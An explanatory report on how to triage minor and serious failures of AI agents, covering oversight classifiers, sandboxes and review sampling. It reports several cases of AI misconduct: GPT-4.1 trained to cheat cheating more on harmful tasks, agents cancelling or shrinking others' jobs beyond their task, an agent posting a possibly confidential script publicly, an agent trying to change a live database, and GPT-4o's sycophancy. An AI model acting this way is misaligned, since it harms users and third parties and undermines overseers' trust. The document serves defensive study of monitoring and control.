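Missed failures can teach bad habits if a team uses sessions that passed review as examples of good work. With sessions of 200 actions, one failure per 1,000 actions and 83% recall, about one in 30 of the sessions with no detected failure would still contain one. Even minor failures could matter. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that training GPT-4.1 to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm raised its rate of successful cheating on tasks where cheating did serious harm from 28% to 78%. That training set was full of deliberate cheating on similar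 artificial tasks, so a few honest mistakes among thousands of good sessions would probably have a much smaller effect.

Results from *Teaching Claude Why* suggest a better use for review findings. If a reviewer finds that an agent cancelled a colleague's job because the name looked right, the team could write examples about jobs, files, branches and servers that explain why ownership matters. The team could then test the agent on a kind of resource the examples don't mention.

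### Giving one agent responsibility for the whole

Some failures depend on how several agents divide the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents that used the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible with the data provided. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught.

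In the basic team, a manager split the work among eight coders who couldn't message each other. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team scored 59 percentage points below the single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. On another task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's results when working alone, or in a team on another task, are therefore a poor guide to how safely a team will work.

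Much of the gap on the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it harmed patients and try to fix it. The researchers estimated how much each arrangement improved on the basic team across five Claude models, and how much of the gain those three behaviours explained:

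| Arrangement | Gain in safety score | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 points | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 points | 62% |

The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. It didn't make agents test more or notice more problems, so it probably worked by making each of them more cautious. Only the combination worked reliably. The lead alone had uneven effects across models, the document alone gave modest and inconsistent gains, and the group chat's gain could have been due to chance.

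Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. On the sepsis task, telling every coder they were personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap either, but giving that responsibility to one coder worked much better.

These scores measure a trade-off more than mistakes, because catching more sepsis cases meant treating more patients and spending more money. The link to diffusion of responsibility was also weaker on the news task, where the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. But diffusion of responsibility could easily happen with minor failures too. An agent might see that another agent's script saves files in the wrong folder and leave it alone because the script isn't part of its task.

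Users often want agents to stay within their assigned tasks, since overeager agents cause failures by going beyond them. Telling every agent to fix any problem it sees could prevent some failures and cause others. Naming a single lead limits that risk to one agent, but the lead can change every file, so its mistakes can do more damage than any other agent's. Keeping saved copies of changed files is therefore most important for the lead.

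## When correcting the average is enough, and when small failures add up

Retraining improves an agent's future behaviour but can't repair failures that already happened. In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that this hardly matters in a low-stakes setting, where a small number of decisions can't do much harm. Developers have to score the AI's decisions correctly and keep retraining it on the situations it meets, but they don't have to foresee every difficult situation. When the work changes, the AI may do badly for a while, but it adapts before the losses grow large.

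Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, build on this argument. Its formal version uses three quantities:

- ρ (rho), the most harm any one decision can do if the AI behaves well afterwards
- *k*, the delay before retraining, counted in decisions
- *T*, the total number of decisions

The shortfall is how much worse things turn out than if the AI had decided well every time. With perfect scoring, the total shortfall over *T* decisions is at most a constant times ρ*k*√*T*. The limit on the average shortfall per decision therefore shrinks as the AI makes more decisions. With 100 times as many decisions, the limit on the total grows tenfold, so the limit on the average falls to a tenth.

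Christiano's reasoning is easiest to follow when the AI retrains after every decision, so that *k* = 1:

1. Compare the AI's first decision with what a well-behaved AI would have done, assuming good behaviour from then on in both cases. The gap is the loss from that decision alone, and it is at most ρ.
2. Do the same for each later decision, starting from the situation that the earlier ones really produced.
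3. Add up the gaps. Each comparison starts where the previous one ended, so the sum is exactly the total shortfall.
4. Correct scoring measures these same gaps, so training can reduce them directly. For convex problems, in which training can't get stuck on a second-best solution, the sum grows no faster than ρ√*T*.

The result gives a long-run guarantee but a poor forecast. Each decision adds at most ρ to the shortfall, so the shortfall can't exceed ρ*T* even without the result. Ignoring the constant, the bound improves on that limit only when *T* is greater than *k*². A team that retrains every 10,000 actions would need more than 100 million actions before the bound became useful. Because *k* counts decisions rather than days, a team that doubles its number of agents without retraining more often also doubles *k*. Bounds like this cover the worst possible sequence of situations, so ordinary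 work should go better.

### What the argument takes for granted

Neural networks aren't convex, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to them. Christiano expects training to behave similarly in practice, but he hasn't proved that it does.

Perfect scoring is a much stronger assumption. Buhl and colleagues allow for a share of decisions, ε′, that stay wrong because the scoring is imperfect, and the bound becomes

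ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*

The added part grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so the average never falls to zero. If one action in 1,000 stays wrong and each error costs $5, 10 million actions lose $50,000, the entire loss in the running example. Retraining more often reduces *k*, but only better scoring reduces ε′.

The argument also holds only if mistakes are recoverable. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out that nearly all learning theory assumes they are. In its example, an agent must choose between two unfamiliar actions, one of which leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. The agent can't safely find out which is which by trying them.

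Their solution is to have the agent ask a mentor when a situation is unlike any it has seen. They prove that such an agent can approach the mentor's performance while asking less and less often, even when some errors are permanent. But it may learn very slowly. If it takes ten dimensions to describe how similar two situations are, making 100 times as many decisions raises the upper bound on the total shortfall about 81-fold, compared with tenfold for Christiano's bound.

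Developers can make some settings low-stakes by design. Buhl and colleagues describe a research agent that works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a report. The developers then reset the data centre. Suppose each run has 2,000 actions, one action in 1,000 goes wrong, and ten mistakes in the same data spoil a result. The chance of ten or more mistakes in one run is about 1 in 20,000. Over ten runs with resets, the chance that at least one has ten or more mistakes is about 1 in 2,000. If mistakes carried over between runs, the chance of having at least ten by the end of the tenth run would be 99.5%.

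Christiano warns that a situation can be unsafe even when each decision has low stakes. Even if every large change has to happen in small steps over thousands of days, things can "deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces" that people don't understand. In that case nobody can score the pieces correctly, so retraining can't help. All these estimates assume that errors are unintentional, so an AI that deliberately spread harm across many small actions would make them unreliable.

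### When one fault causes many failures

The data centre calculation treats mistakes as independent. Common-cause failures can make the worst case far worse without changing the average.

Suppose agents take 1 million actions and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing independently. Now suppose instead that the actions come in 100 batches of 10,000, and each batch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a shared fault that makes every action in it fail:

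| | Independent failures | Shared faults |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Standard deviation | 32 | 3,161 |
| Chance of no failures | practically zero | 90% |
| Chance of at least 10,000 failures | practically zero | 10% |

The standard deviation measures how much the count typically differs from its average. At $5 per failure, both systems lose $5,000 on average, but the system with shared faults has a one in ten chance of losing at least $50,000.

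A clean record is also much weaker evidence when actions share faults. By the rule of three, 1 million independent actions without a failure implies a failure rate below about 3 in a million. If those actions came in 100 batches, and each batch succeeds or fails as a whole, the record amounts to 100 observations and the limit rises to about 3 in 100.

Shared faults in AI services are sometimes hard to recognise. InfoQ (2025) describes three overlapping bugs in Anthropic's systems, one of which affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 during the worst hour. The bugs produced different symptoms on different hardware, so users' reports didn't point to a single cause.

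Something similar happened to Claude Code in spring 2026. Anthropic traced a decline in quality to three product changes, including an instruction to write less, which it added on April 16 and removed on April 20. The instruction hurt coding in three models. Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first the reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems.

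Using models from several companies protects against a fault in one company's servers, but less against mistakes the models share. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, so the models tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. At a correlation of 0.78, averaging three equally accurate models reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with 67% if their errors were independent. Some answers may have been in the models' training data, which could affect the correlations. Forecasting is also very different from editing files.

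Correlated errors can also concentrate harm on the same people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) discusses earlier work on hiring and similar decisions, where systems built from the same components may all exclude the same person. Suppose ten employers each use a system that wrongly rejects 5% of good applicants. If the errors are independent, practically nobody is wrongly rejected by all ten. If the systems all make the same errors, 5% of good applicants are. The average error rate is the same in both cases, but shared errors can do more harm because ten wrong rejections may keep someone out of work, while one is a nuisance.

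### When a few large losses dominate

People often label a failure minor because of its type, such as a deleted branch or a changed setting, before they know what it cost. Even if almost all failures of that type are minor, a few very expensive ones can account for most of the money lost.

The Pareto distribution is a standard model for losses like this. If *m* is the smallest possible loss, the chance that a loss exceeds *x* is

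(*m*/*x*)^α

for any *x* above *m*. A lower α makes large losses more common. When α is greater than 1, the average loss is α*m*/(α − 1), and losses above *x* account for a share (*m*/*x*)^(α − 1) of the expected total. In this table, every row has an average loss of $5:

| α | Median loss | Share of total from the costliest 1% | Share from losses above $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $4.20 | 5% | under 0.1% |
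| 1.5 | $2.65 | 22% | 1% |
| 1.1 | $0.85 | 66% | 37% |

When α is 1.1, half of all failures cost less than $0.85, and only about one in 60,000 costs more than $10,000. A team that studies 10,000 failures has an 85% chance of seeing none that large. Without one, the failures in its sample would cost $3.16 on average. The automated check in the running example stops paying for itself when the average failure costs less than about $3.60, so this team would probably turn it off, even though the true average is $5.

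If backups and narrow permissions capped every loss at $100, the average loss would fall from $5 to $2.35, even though the cap would affect only about one failure in 380. The cap would also make the low-stakes argument more plausible, because ρ depends on the worst decision an agent can make, however rare it is.

The value of α in this example is an assumption. It is hard to estimate from experience because the largest losses, which matter most, are the ones a team has seen least often.

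### When reasonable actions add up to a bad result

If we estimate total harm by multiplying the number of failures by their average harm, we assume that one failure doesn't change how much harm another does. That may be false when agents share something limited, such as a road or a budget. Each action can look fine on its own, while the harm comes from many agents doing the same thing.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave groups of 50 AI agents a choice of roads. After one sentence was added warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. In mixed groups, people increasingly took the road the agents avoided.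 With 15 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44, a gap that the overall average of 71 minutes does not show.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that work for different people and share a resource. They compared a single agent acting for everyone with a team in which each person had their own agent and the agents could message one another. Scores are percentages of the best achievable result:

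| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth setting, where agents arranged group meals and trips, the single agent honoured a particular person's request about twice as often as the teams did.

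In the computing task, the budget couldn't cover all the jobs, so someone had to decide which jobs mattered most. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to sixteen agents. Agents built on some other models often shut down or shrank other users' jobs without agreement. Runs where this happened usually scored higher, so blocking every such action could protect individual users but make the group's result worse.

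At the clinic, the agents often had the information they needed but didn't act on it. Many Opus 5 agents booked an urgent patient for a later day rather than move someone's routine appointment. This spared the other patient a change, but the urgent patient missed the deadline. Stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 team's score from 71% to 95%, higher than the single agent's.

When arranging meals and trips, agents often committed to a plan too early. A person's request reached the agent making the final booking in at least 94% of completed runs, but that agent had the message in its context when it booked in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues repeated the failed runs with a rule that blocked booking until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of the runs with this rule, compared with 46% of those repeated without it. Letting only one lead agent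 book made little difference, although a lead agent had helped considerably with the computing budget.

The researchers designed the scenarios so that agents couldn't satisfy everyone, and ordinary work may involve less conflict. But the results show a problem with retraining on individual scores. An agent that protects its own user's jobs could score well every time while the group gets a third of what was possible, so the scoring has to include the effect on other people.

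#### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, the company had 500 million active users. One flattering answer usually does little harm, but the harm can add up across that many people. If the update reached a tenth of them and led one in 1,000 of those people to a decision that cost $50, the total would be $2.5 million.

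OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer agreement. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's automated behaviour tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but none of the pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy.

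Because the scoring was wrong, more retraining on the same signals would probably have made the model more sycophantic. Asking users to report bad answers might not have helped either, because many liked the answers. In its first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

OpenAI responded quickly. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday, changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about another day. The rollback corrected future conversations but couldn't undo any impulsive decisions people had already made.

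### Whether minor failures warn of serious ones

Minor failures might deserve more attention than their direct harm warrants if they predict serious ones. Workplace safety experts have argued about this since 1931, when Herbert Heinrich published an estimate that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and 1 causes a major injury. Many people concluded that preventing minor accidents would prevent major ones in the same proportion.

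Manuele's *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) argues that the ratio has no sound basis. Nobody can find the original data, and Heinrich changed the description of the 330 accidents between editions without explanation. In the first edition they all had "the same cause", but by the third they were of the same kind and involved the same person. The number of cases is also unclear. Heinrich's fourth edition mentions over 5,000, while Yorio and Moore's *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018) gives about 50,000. The term "major" is misleading too, because Heinrich used it for any injury reported to an insurer or a state compensation office, and most of those injuries weren't deaths or even broken bones.

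Manuele also cites US insurance data that contradict the idea of equal reductions. Between 1999 and 2003, claims of $10,000 to $50,000 fell only about a third as much as claims under $2,000, and claims above $50,000 fell about a fifth as much. Companies were getting better at preventing minor injuries, but their prevention of serious injuries didn't improve as much.

The best evidence that smaller accidents do have some warning value comes from mining. Moore, Yorio and colleagues (2020), in *Heinrich Revisited*, used records from 27,466 US mines to test whether accidents in one year predicted a death at the same mine in the next. The table shows how much each additional accident raised the probability of a fatal event:

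| Accident in the previous year | Without adjusting for hours worked | After adjusting |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | 8% | 2% |
| Injury needing medical treatment | 19% | about 1%, not significant |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 10% | about 1%, not significant |
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 times as likely | 37% |

Adjusting for hours matters because a mine where people work more hours has more accidents of every kind. Without the adjustment, minor injuries would predict deaths even if the two had completely different causes, in which case preventing minor injuries wouldn't prevent deaths. But adjusting can also hide part of a real effect, so Moore and colleagues treat the two columns as upper and lower limits.

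Near misses kept some predictive value while minor injuries lost theirs, possibly because the near misses in these records were dangerous events. Nearly three quarters were roof falls, and most of the rest were hoisting failures, fires or explosions. The minor injuries came mostly from lifting materials, using hand tools and slipping. Handling materials caused about a third of them but wasn't among the ten leading causes of death. Manuele makes a similar exception, accepting that frequent accidents may predict severe ones when they involve a powerful source of energy, such as heavy vehicles or electricity.

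The equivalent for an AI agent would be a mistake made with powerful access. If an agent tries to delete a live database and a permission error stops it, the attempt does no harm, but the same mistake could be disastrous with a different access key. A badly worded comment in a code file probably reveals much less about the risk to the database, even if it takes someone five minutes to rewrite.

There is little direct evidence from AI systems. Before the GPT-4o update, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the measured results were positive, and later concluded that the testers had noticed something important. But this is one case, chosen because the warning turned out to be right. Without knowing how often testers had similar doubts about harmless updates, nobody can calculate how well such a warning predicts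 a real problem.

Training GPT-4.1 to cheat on low-harm tasks also made it cheat more on high-harm ones, which is stronger evidence of a shared cause. But that experiment tested deliberate cheating, so it doesn't show that an agent prone to honest mistakes is also likely to cause disasters.

A company with enough records could repeat the mining study on its own agents, using the number of actions in place of hours worked. It would need many serious failures to get a clear answer. The mining study had 668 fatal events, which was still too few to analyse each cause separately.

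## Deciding which failures get which treatment

Most teams will never have enough serious failures to learn from them which minor failures matter, so they have to sort actions in advance. Anthropic and OpenAI both do this for their coding agents, mainly by what an action could damage.

### How Claude Code and Codex divide actions

Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions into three tiers, which Anthropic describes as follows:

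1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, run without a check. So does anything the user has allowed with a narrow rule.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check. People can review them later through version control, and routine coding doesn't have to wait for a classifier.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

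An agent fixing a bug might read 30 files and edit four of them without any check. The classifier would then check the shell command that installs a new package.

The classifier's default rules block four kinds of action: those that permanently destroy or leak data, those that weaken security (such as turning off logs), those that rely on things the agent has no reason to trust, and those that skip review or affect other people's work. None of these rules concerns how well the agent writes code. The target of a command can matter more than the command itself. For example, an agent may push changes to its own working branch but not directly to the main one.

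The second tier relies on edits being reversible and affecting only the project. In Ji and colleagues' tests, some edits had wider effects, cancelling other people's jobs.

Codex draws the line at the edge of its sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues show what happened to the 10,000 actions in their illustrative snapshot:

| Outcome | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
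| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, then continued by a safer route | 4 |
| Denied, then stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted somebody for each of the 720 requests to leave the sandbox. At 18 seconds per request, that would have taken 3.6 hours, while the three remaining questions take less than a minute.

The snapshot doesn't show how many failures the review prevented. Auto-review refuses about 0.9% of the requests that users had approved themselves, and at that rate 720 harmless requests would lead to six or seven denials, so all 7 denials could be false alarms. If failures were spread evenly over the 10,000 actions, more than nine in ten would happen inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions. That is acceptable only if the sandbox keeps those failures small. The proportions also depend on the work and the sandbox's settings, so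 a team whose agents manage servers would probably send far more actions to review.

If an agent uses a shell command to delete a folder inside the project, Claude Code's classifier checks the command, while Codex can run it without review. Codex's approach takes less computation and works well if somebody has a copy of the folder.

### What happened when Meta stopped looking for minor violations

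Neither company has reported what happens when it stops checking a type of action. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has done something similar on a very large scale, though with people's posts rather than AI actions.

Meta's automated filters used to scan for any violation of its rules. In January 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that they would focus on illegal content and severe violations. Fortune (2025) lists terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams as Meta's examples of these. For less severe violations, Meta would wait for somebody to report a post before acting. It would also require higher confidence before the filters removed anything. Zuckerberg said the tradeoff was that Meta would "catch less bad stuff".

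Meta changed how it removed content because of false alarms. In December 2024 it was removing millions of posts and other items every day, and it estimated that one or two in ten of these removals were mistakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company then switched off the automated systems that made too many mistakes while it improved them, and sometimes required several layers of review before a removal. Mistakes in the United States fell by half in one quarter, and by the time of Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) they had fallen by more than 75%.

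Meta measures the harm that remains by prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Between the end of 2024 and early 2025, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, or about one more view in every 10,000. Meta attributed this to a spike in bad posts in March. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose more, from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta said was partly because of its efforts to reduce mistakes.

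Later in 2025 Meta began to publish a worldwide figure for precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was still wrong. Meta estimates precision by having people label a sample of the content it removed (*Precision*, 2025), so the figure doesn't measure how many violations stayed up.

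#### Whether the trade was a good one

Critics argue that Meta made fewer mistakes mostly because it removed less. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that spam removals fell from 730 million to 366 million in one quarter, and that Facebook acted on fewer hateful posts than in any quarter since 2018. Social Media Today makes the same argument and notes that Meta's proactive detection of bullying fell by 20% over three quarters.

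Meta's own figures support the critics on this point. If one or two in ten removals were wrong at first and one in ten was wrong later, a 75% fall in mistakes means removals fell by between half and three quarters. This estimate is rough because the 75% applies to the United States and the later error rate to the whole world. Still, it suggests that the fall in mistakes came more from removing less content than from better judgement.

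Removing less could still be the right choice if little harm follows, but Meta's prevalence figures are hard to compare over time. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, points out that the January announcement also changed what counts as a violation. Some posts that used to count as hate speech no longer do, so prevalence could stay level while people saw more of those posts. The problem is smaller for bullying, which is a separate category. But Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* says that the bullying figure includes only cases that a reviewer can recognise without deeper context, which excludes a cruel joke that only the victim would understand.

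Meta also changed how it measures. In the third quarter of 2025, it reported another rise in bullying on Facebook and attributed the rise largely to new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples. If Meta is right, nobody can tell from the figures whether bullying itself increased.

SMEX also doubts that user reports can replace proactive detection, because people use the reporting tools inconsistently. It quotes a warning from Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions, that harmful posts may stay up longer where few people report them. Fortune reported that Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, was more worried about this reliance on reports than about the end of fact-checking, which had received most of the attention. EFF, a digital rights group, condemned the new hate speech rules but thought less automated flagging and more appeals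 staff were good measures in theory.

The average number of mistakes also may not show who suffers from them. According to leaked Facebook documents cited in *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025), algorithms looking for terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77% of the time. Switching off such a filter could be a large improvement for people who post in Arabic, but Kayyali calls getting rid of automation entirely a dangerous experiment.

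Meta continued to hide bullying from teenagers before anyone reported it, because the same post can do more harm to them than to adults. It also partly reversed course on violent content. After prevalence rose, Meta improved its enforcement guidance and later adjusted its proactive detection. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) credits that adjustment with a fall in prevalence on Facebook from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% in late 2025.

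#### Cheaper detection in 2026

In March 2026 Meta announced that it was moving to more advanced AI for enforcement. In an early test described in Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the new systems found more than twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. By the second quarter, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook had fallen from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. In its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), Meta attributes the fall to language models it used "to close enforcement gaps". Precision was about 91% on Facebook and had risen to about 92% on Instagram.

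Nudity wasn't among Meta's examples of severe violations, so the fall in its prevalence suggests that looking for milder violations becomes worthwhile again once detection gets cheaper or more accurate. But Meta had also said it would start using AI to measure prevalence in the same set of reports, so some of the fall could come from the new method.

People still argue about the new systems' mistakes. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, reports that language models had taken over about half of Meta's review requests by June. Meta says the models make 13% fewer errors than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. But Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that employees quoted by the Guardian say the systems often remove posts they shouldn't and users find it harder to get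 mistakes corrected.

Even a short mistake can do serious harm at the wrong moment. On October 17, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes. Organisers said this happened at the height of a national day of action, and restoring the account couldn't make up for the time they lost that afternoon. On most days the failure would have been minor. In Brazil, Meta told the electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Reviews of ordinary accounts can be slower.

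#### What carries over to AI agents

Other people see a bullying post and can report it, but often nobody sees an agent's needless change to a setting, so waiting for reports would work worse with agents. False alarms also do less harm with agents. When Meta removes a post by mistake, it silences a person, while a coding agent whose action is blocked by mistake can usually find another way to do the task. Both differences make the case for giving up checks weaker for agents than for posts.

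On the other hand, companies that run agents have more alternatives to checking than Meta does. They can retrain an agent, limit its access or save copies of its files, but Meta can do little of this with its users. If a team stops checking agents' edits, it can still rely on version control. Meta had no comparable fallback when it stopped looking for bullying.

### Five questions

Anthropic and OpenAI each designed their rules for one product. Five questions extend the same reasoning to other kinds of failure:

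1. Can someone undo the harm? If so, the action can usually run, as long as the means of undoing it works. If not, any protection has to come before the action.
2. Is the size of the harm bounded? If one action could do far more damage than usual, limit what it can reach. If that isn't possible, treat the failure as severe.
3. How often does it occur? The failure rate and the average loss together determine whether a check or hardening is worth its cost.
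4. Do the failures share a cause? If so, finding one example in a sample can be enough to fix them all. If not, better training or instructions may still lower the average.
5. How fast can someone respond? If too much harm could build up before then, add a rate limit or a rule that stops the agent automatically.

No single factor determines how to treat a failure. Irreversible harm, for example, calls for a check or a block beforehand only if it could also be large. An agent can't take back a typo in a sent email, but the harm is so small that checking every email for typos would waste money.

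Whether an action can be reversed depends on the system as much as on the action. A deleted folder can be restored only if there is a backup. So it can be easier to make an action reversible than to build a check for it. For example, a team could turn on version history instead of reviewing every deletion.

Nobody has tested these questions as a procedure, and two teams could answer them differently. Here they are applied to four failures in a typical company:

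| | Bad edit under version control | Deleted shared resource | Confidential text posted publicly | Slightly wrong answer given to a million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone undo it? | Yes, if a saved version exists | Only with a backup, and people lose time meanwhile | No, once an outsider has copied it | Future answers only |
| Is its size bounded? | Yes, usually to a few minutes' work | Only by what the agent's access key can delete | No | Small for each user, large in total |
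| How often does it occur? | Often | Rarely | Very rarely | One fault, repeated a million times |
| Is there a shared cause? | Sometimes | Sometimes, such as confusing names | Sometimes | Yes |
| How fast can someone respond? | Usually before the change is merged | Minutes to hours | Rarely fast enough | Hours to days |
| Main treatment | Let it run and review the finished work | Narrow permissions and backups, then a check before deletion | Block public posting, or have a person approve each post | Test before release, release in stages and keep the old version ready |

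#### The bad edit

Reversing an edit that takes two minutes to undo costs about $1.67 at $50 an hour. The automated check in the running example pays for itself only if a failure costs at least $3.60, so it isn't worth using here. This agrees with Claude Code's second tier. If the file isn't under version control, or a live system reads it immediately, the edit belongs in another column.

#### The deleted shared resource

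Suppose deleting the wrong shared folder wastes an hour for each of five people, a loss of $250, and one deletion in 1,000 is wrong. With Anthropic's own error rates, an automated check would prevent about $0.21 of loss per deletion and cost $0.003. But with the error rates that Ji and colleagues measured on targets with similar names, the check would prevent only $0.07 of loss and cost $0.08, mostly from false alarms.

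A backup's value depends less on how similar the folder names are. If it cuts the cost of a wrong deletion from $250 to $25, it saves an average of $0.225 per deletion, and nobody has to tell the right folder from the wrong one. Narrow permissions help in the same way, so both should come before the check. The check can then cover the deletions that the permissions have to allow.

#### The public post

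One agent in Anthropic's incident log tried to share a script for debugging by posting it on a public website. The user might have considered the script confidential. Anthropic's classifier blocks such posts, but it missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. If a company's agents tried this once a month, about one post every 18 months would get through.

If an agent publishes something by mistake, the result might be tolerable for a harmless script but not for a customer database, and the team can't know in advance which it will be. Few agents need to publish anything, so the simplest protection is to remove the ability. An agent that does need to publish can prepare a draft for a person to post. People do poorly when they approve hundreds of commands, but reviewing a few drafts a week is a much better use of their attention.

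#### The slightly wrong answer

Suppose a wrong answer about a refund deadline costs each user an average of five cents. Over a million users, the loss is $50,000, more than the loss from any other failure in these examples. But having a person check each answer would cost 50 cents to prevent a five-cent loss.

Every answer has the same fault, so somebody who finds it once can correct it for everyone. Releasing a new version to 1% of users first would limit the loss to $500, provided someone notices the fault before the wider release. Complaints may not reveal it. Users of OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update often liked the answers they got, and few people look up a refund deadline that sounds right. The team should have someone compare a small random sample of answers with the company's policy.

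### When to change the treatment

The best reason to stop checking a class of actions is a random sample showing that its failure rate is below the break-even rate, which is 0.072% in the running example. If reviewers read about 4,200 random actions and find no failures, the true rate is probably below that, and the team can turn the check off. The sample has to come from the same class, because a low failure rate for file edits doesn't justify turning off the check on deletions.

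The number of actions a check blocks is much weaker evidence, because it also depends on how thorough the check is. If a team turned off half its checks, the number of blocked actions might halve even though the agents behaved the same. This is why Meta's prevalence figures, despite their problems, are more useful than its removal counts.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system for producing such figures every day. It draws a random sample of views, choosing widely seen and risky content more often, and corrects for this when it calculates the result. A language model labels the sample, and the system's developers test the model on examples with known answers. They can break down the same sample in many ways. A team with AI agents could similarly label a daily sample of actions and use it to track wrong deletions,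 needless edits and misdirected files.

Small changes in the rate of a rare failure take very large samples to detect. A simple random sample would need about 1.1 million views in each quarter to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.065% to 0.075%, roughly the size of the increase in bullying on Facebook. Few teams could review that many actions, so teams should move a class of failures from one treatment to the other only when its estimated rate is well above or below the break-even rate.

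The treatment and the measurement should not change at the same time. If reviewers must have new instructions, some can label a sample under the old instructions while others label the same sample under the new ones. The difference between their results shows how much of a later rise in the measured failure rate comes from the new instructions.

Comparing one quarter with the next, as Meta's reports do, can't separate the effect of a policy from the effect of a spike in bad posts. A team that runs AI agents can measure the effect of a check by turning it off in a random half of sessions and comparing the harm in the two halves. This is reasonable only if somebody can undo the failures the check would have caught.

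Some incidents should move a class of failures toward stronger protection even if they happen only once. Anthropic's log includes an agent that tried to change the structure of a live database. One such attempt justifies removing the agent's permission to change the database, because the next one might succeed. A backup that can't be restored also justifies stronger protection, because every failure that relied on it has become irreversible. But a single bad edit doesn't justify checking every edit.

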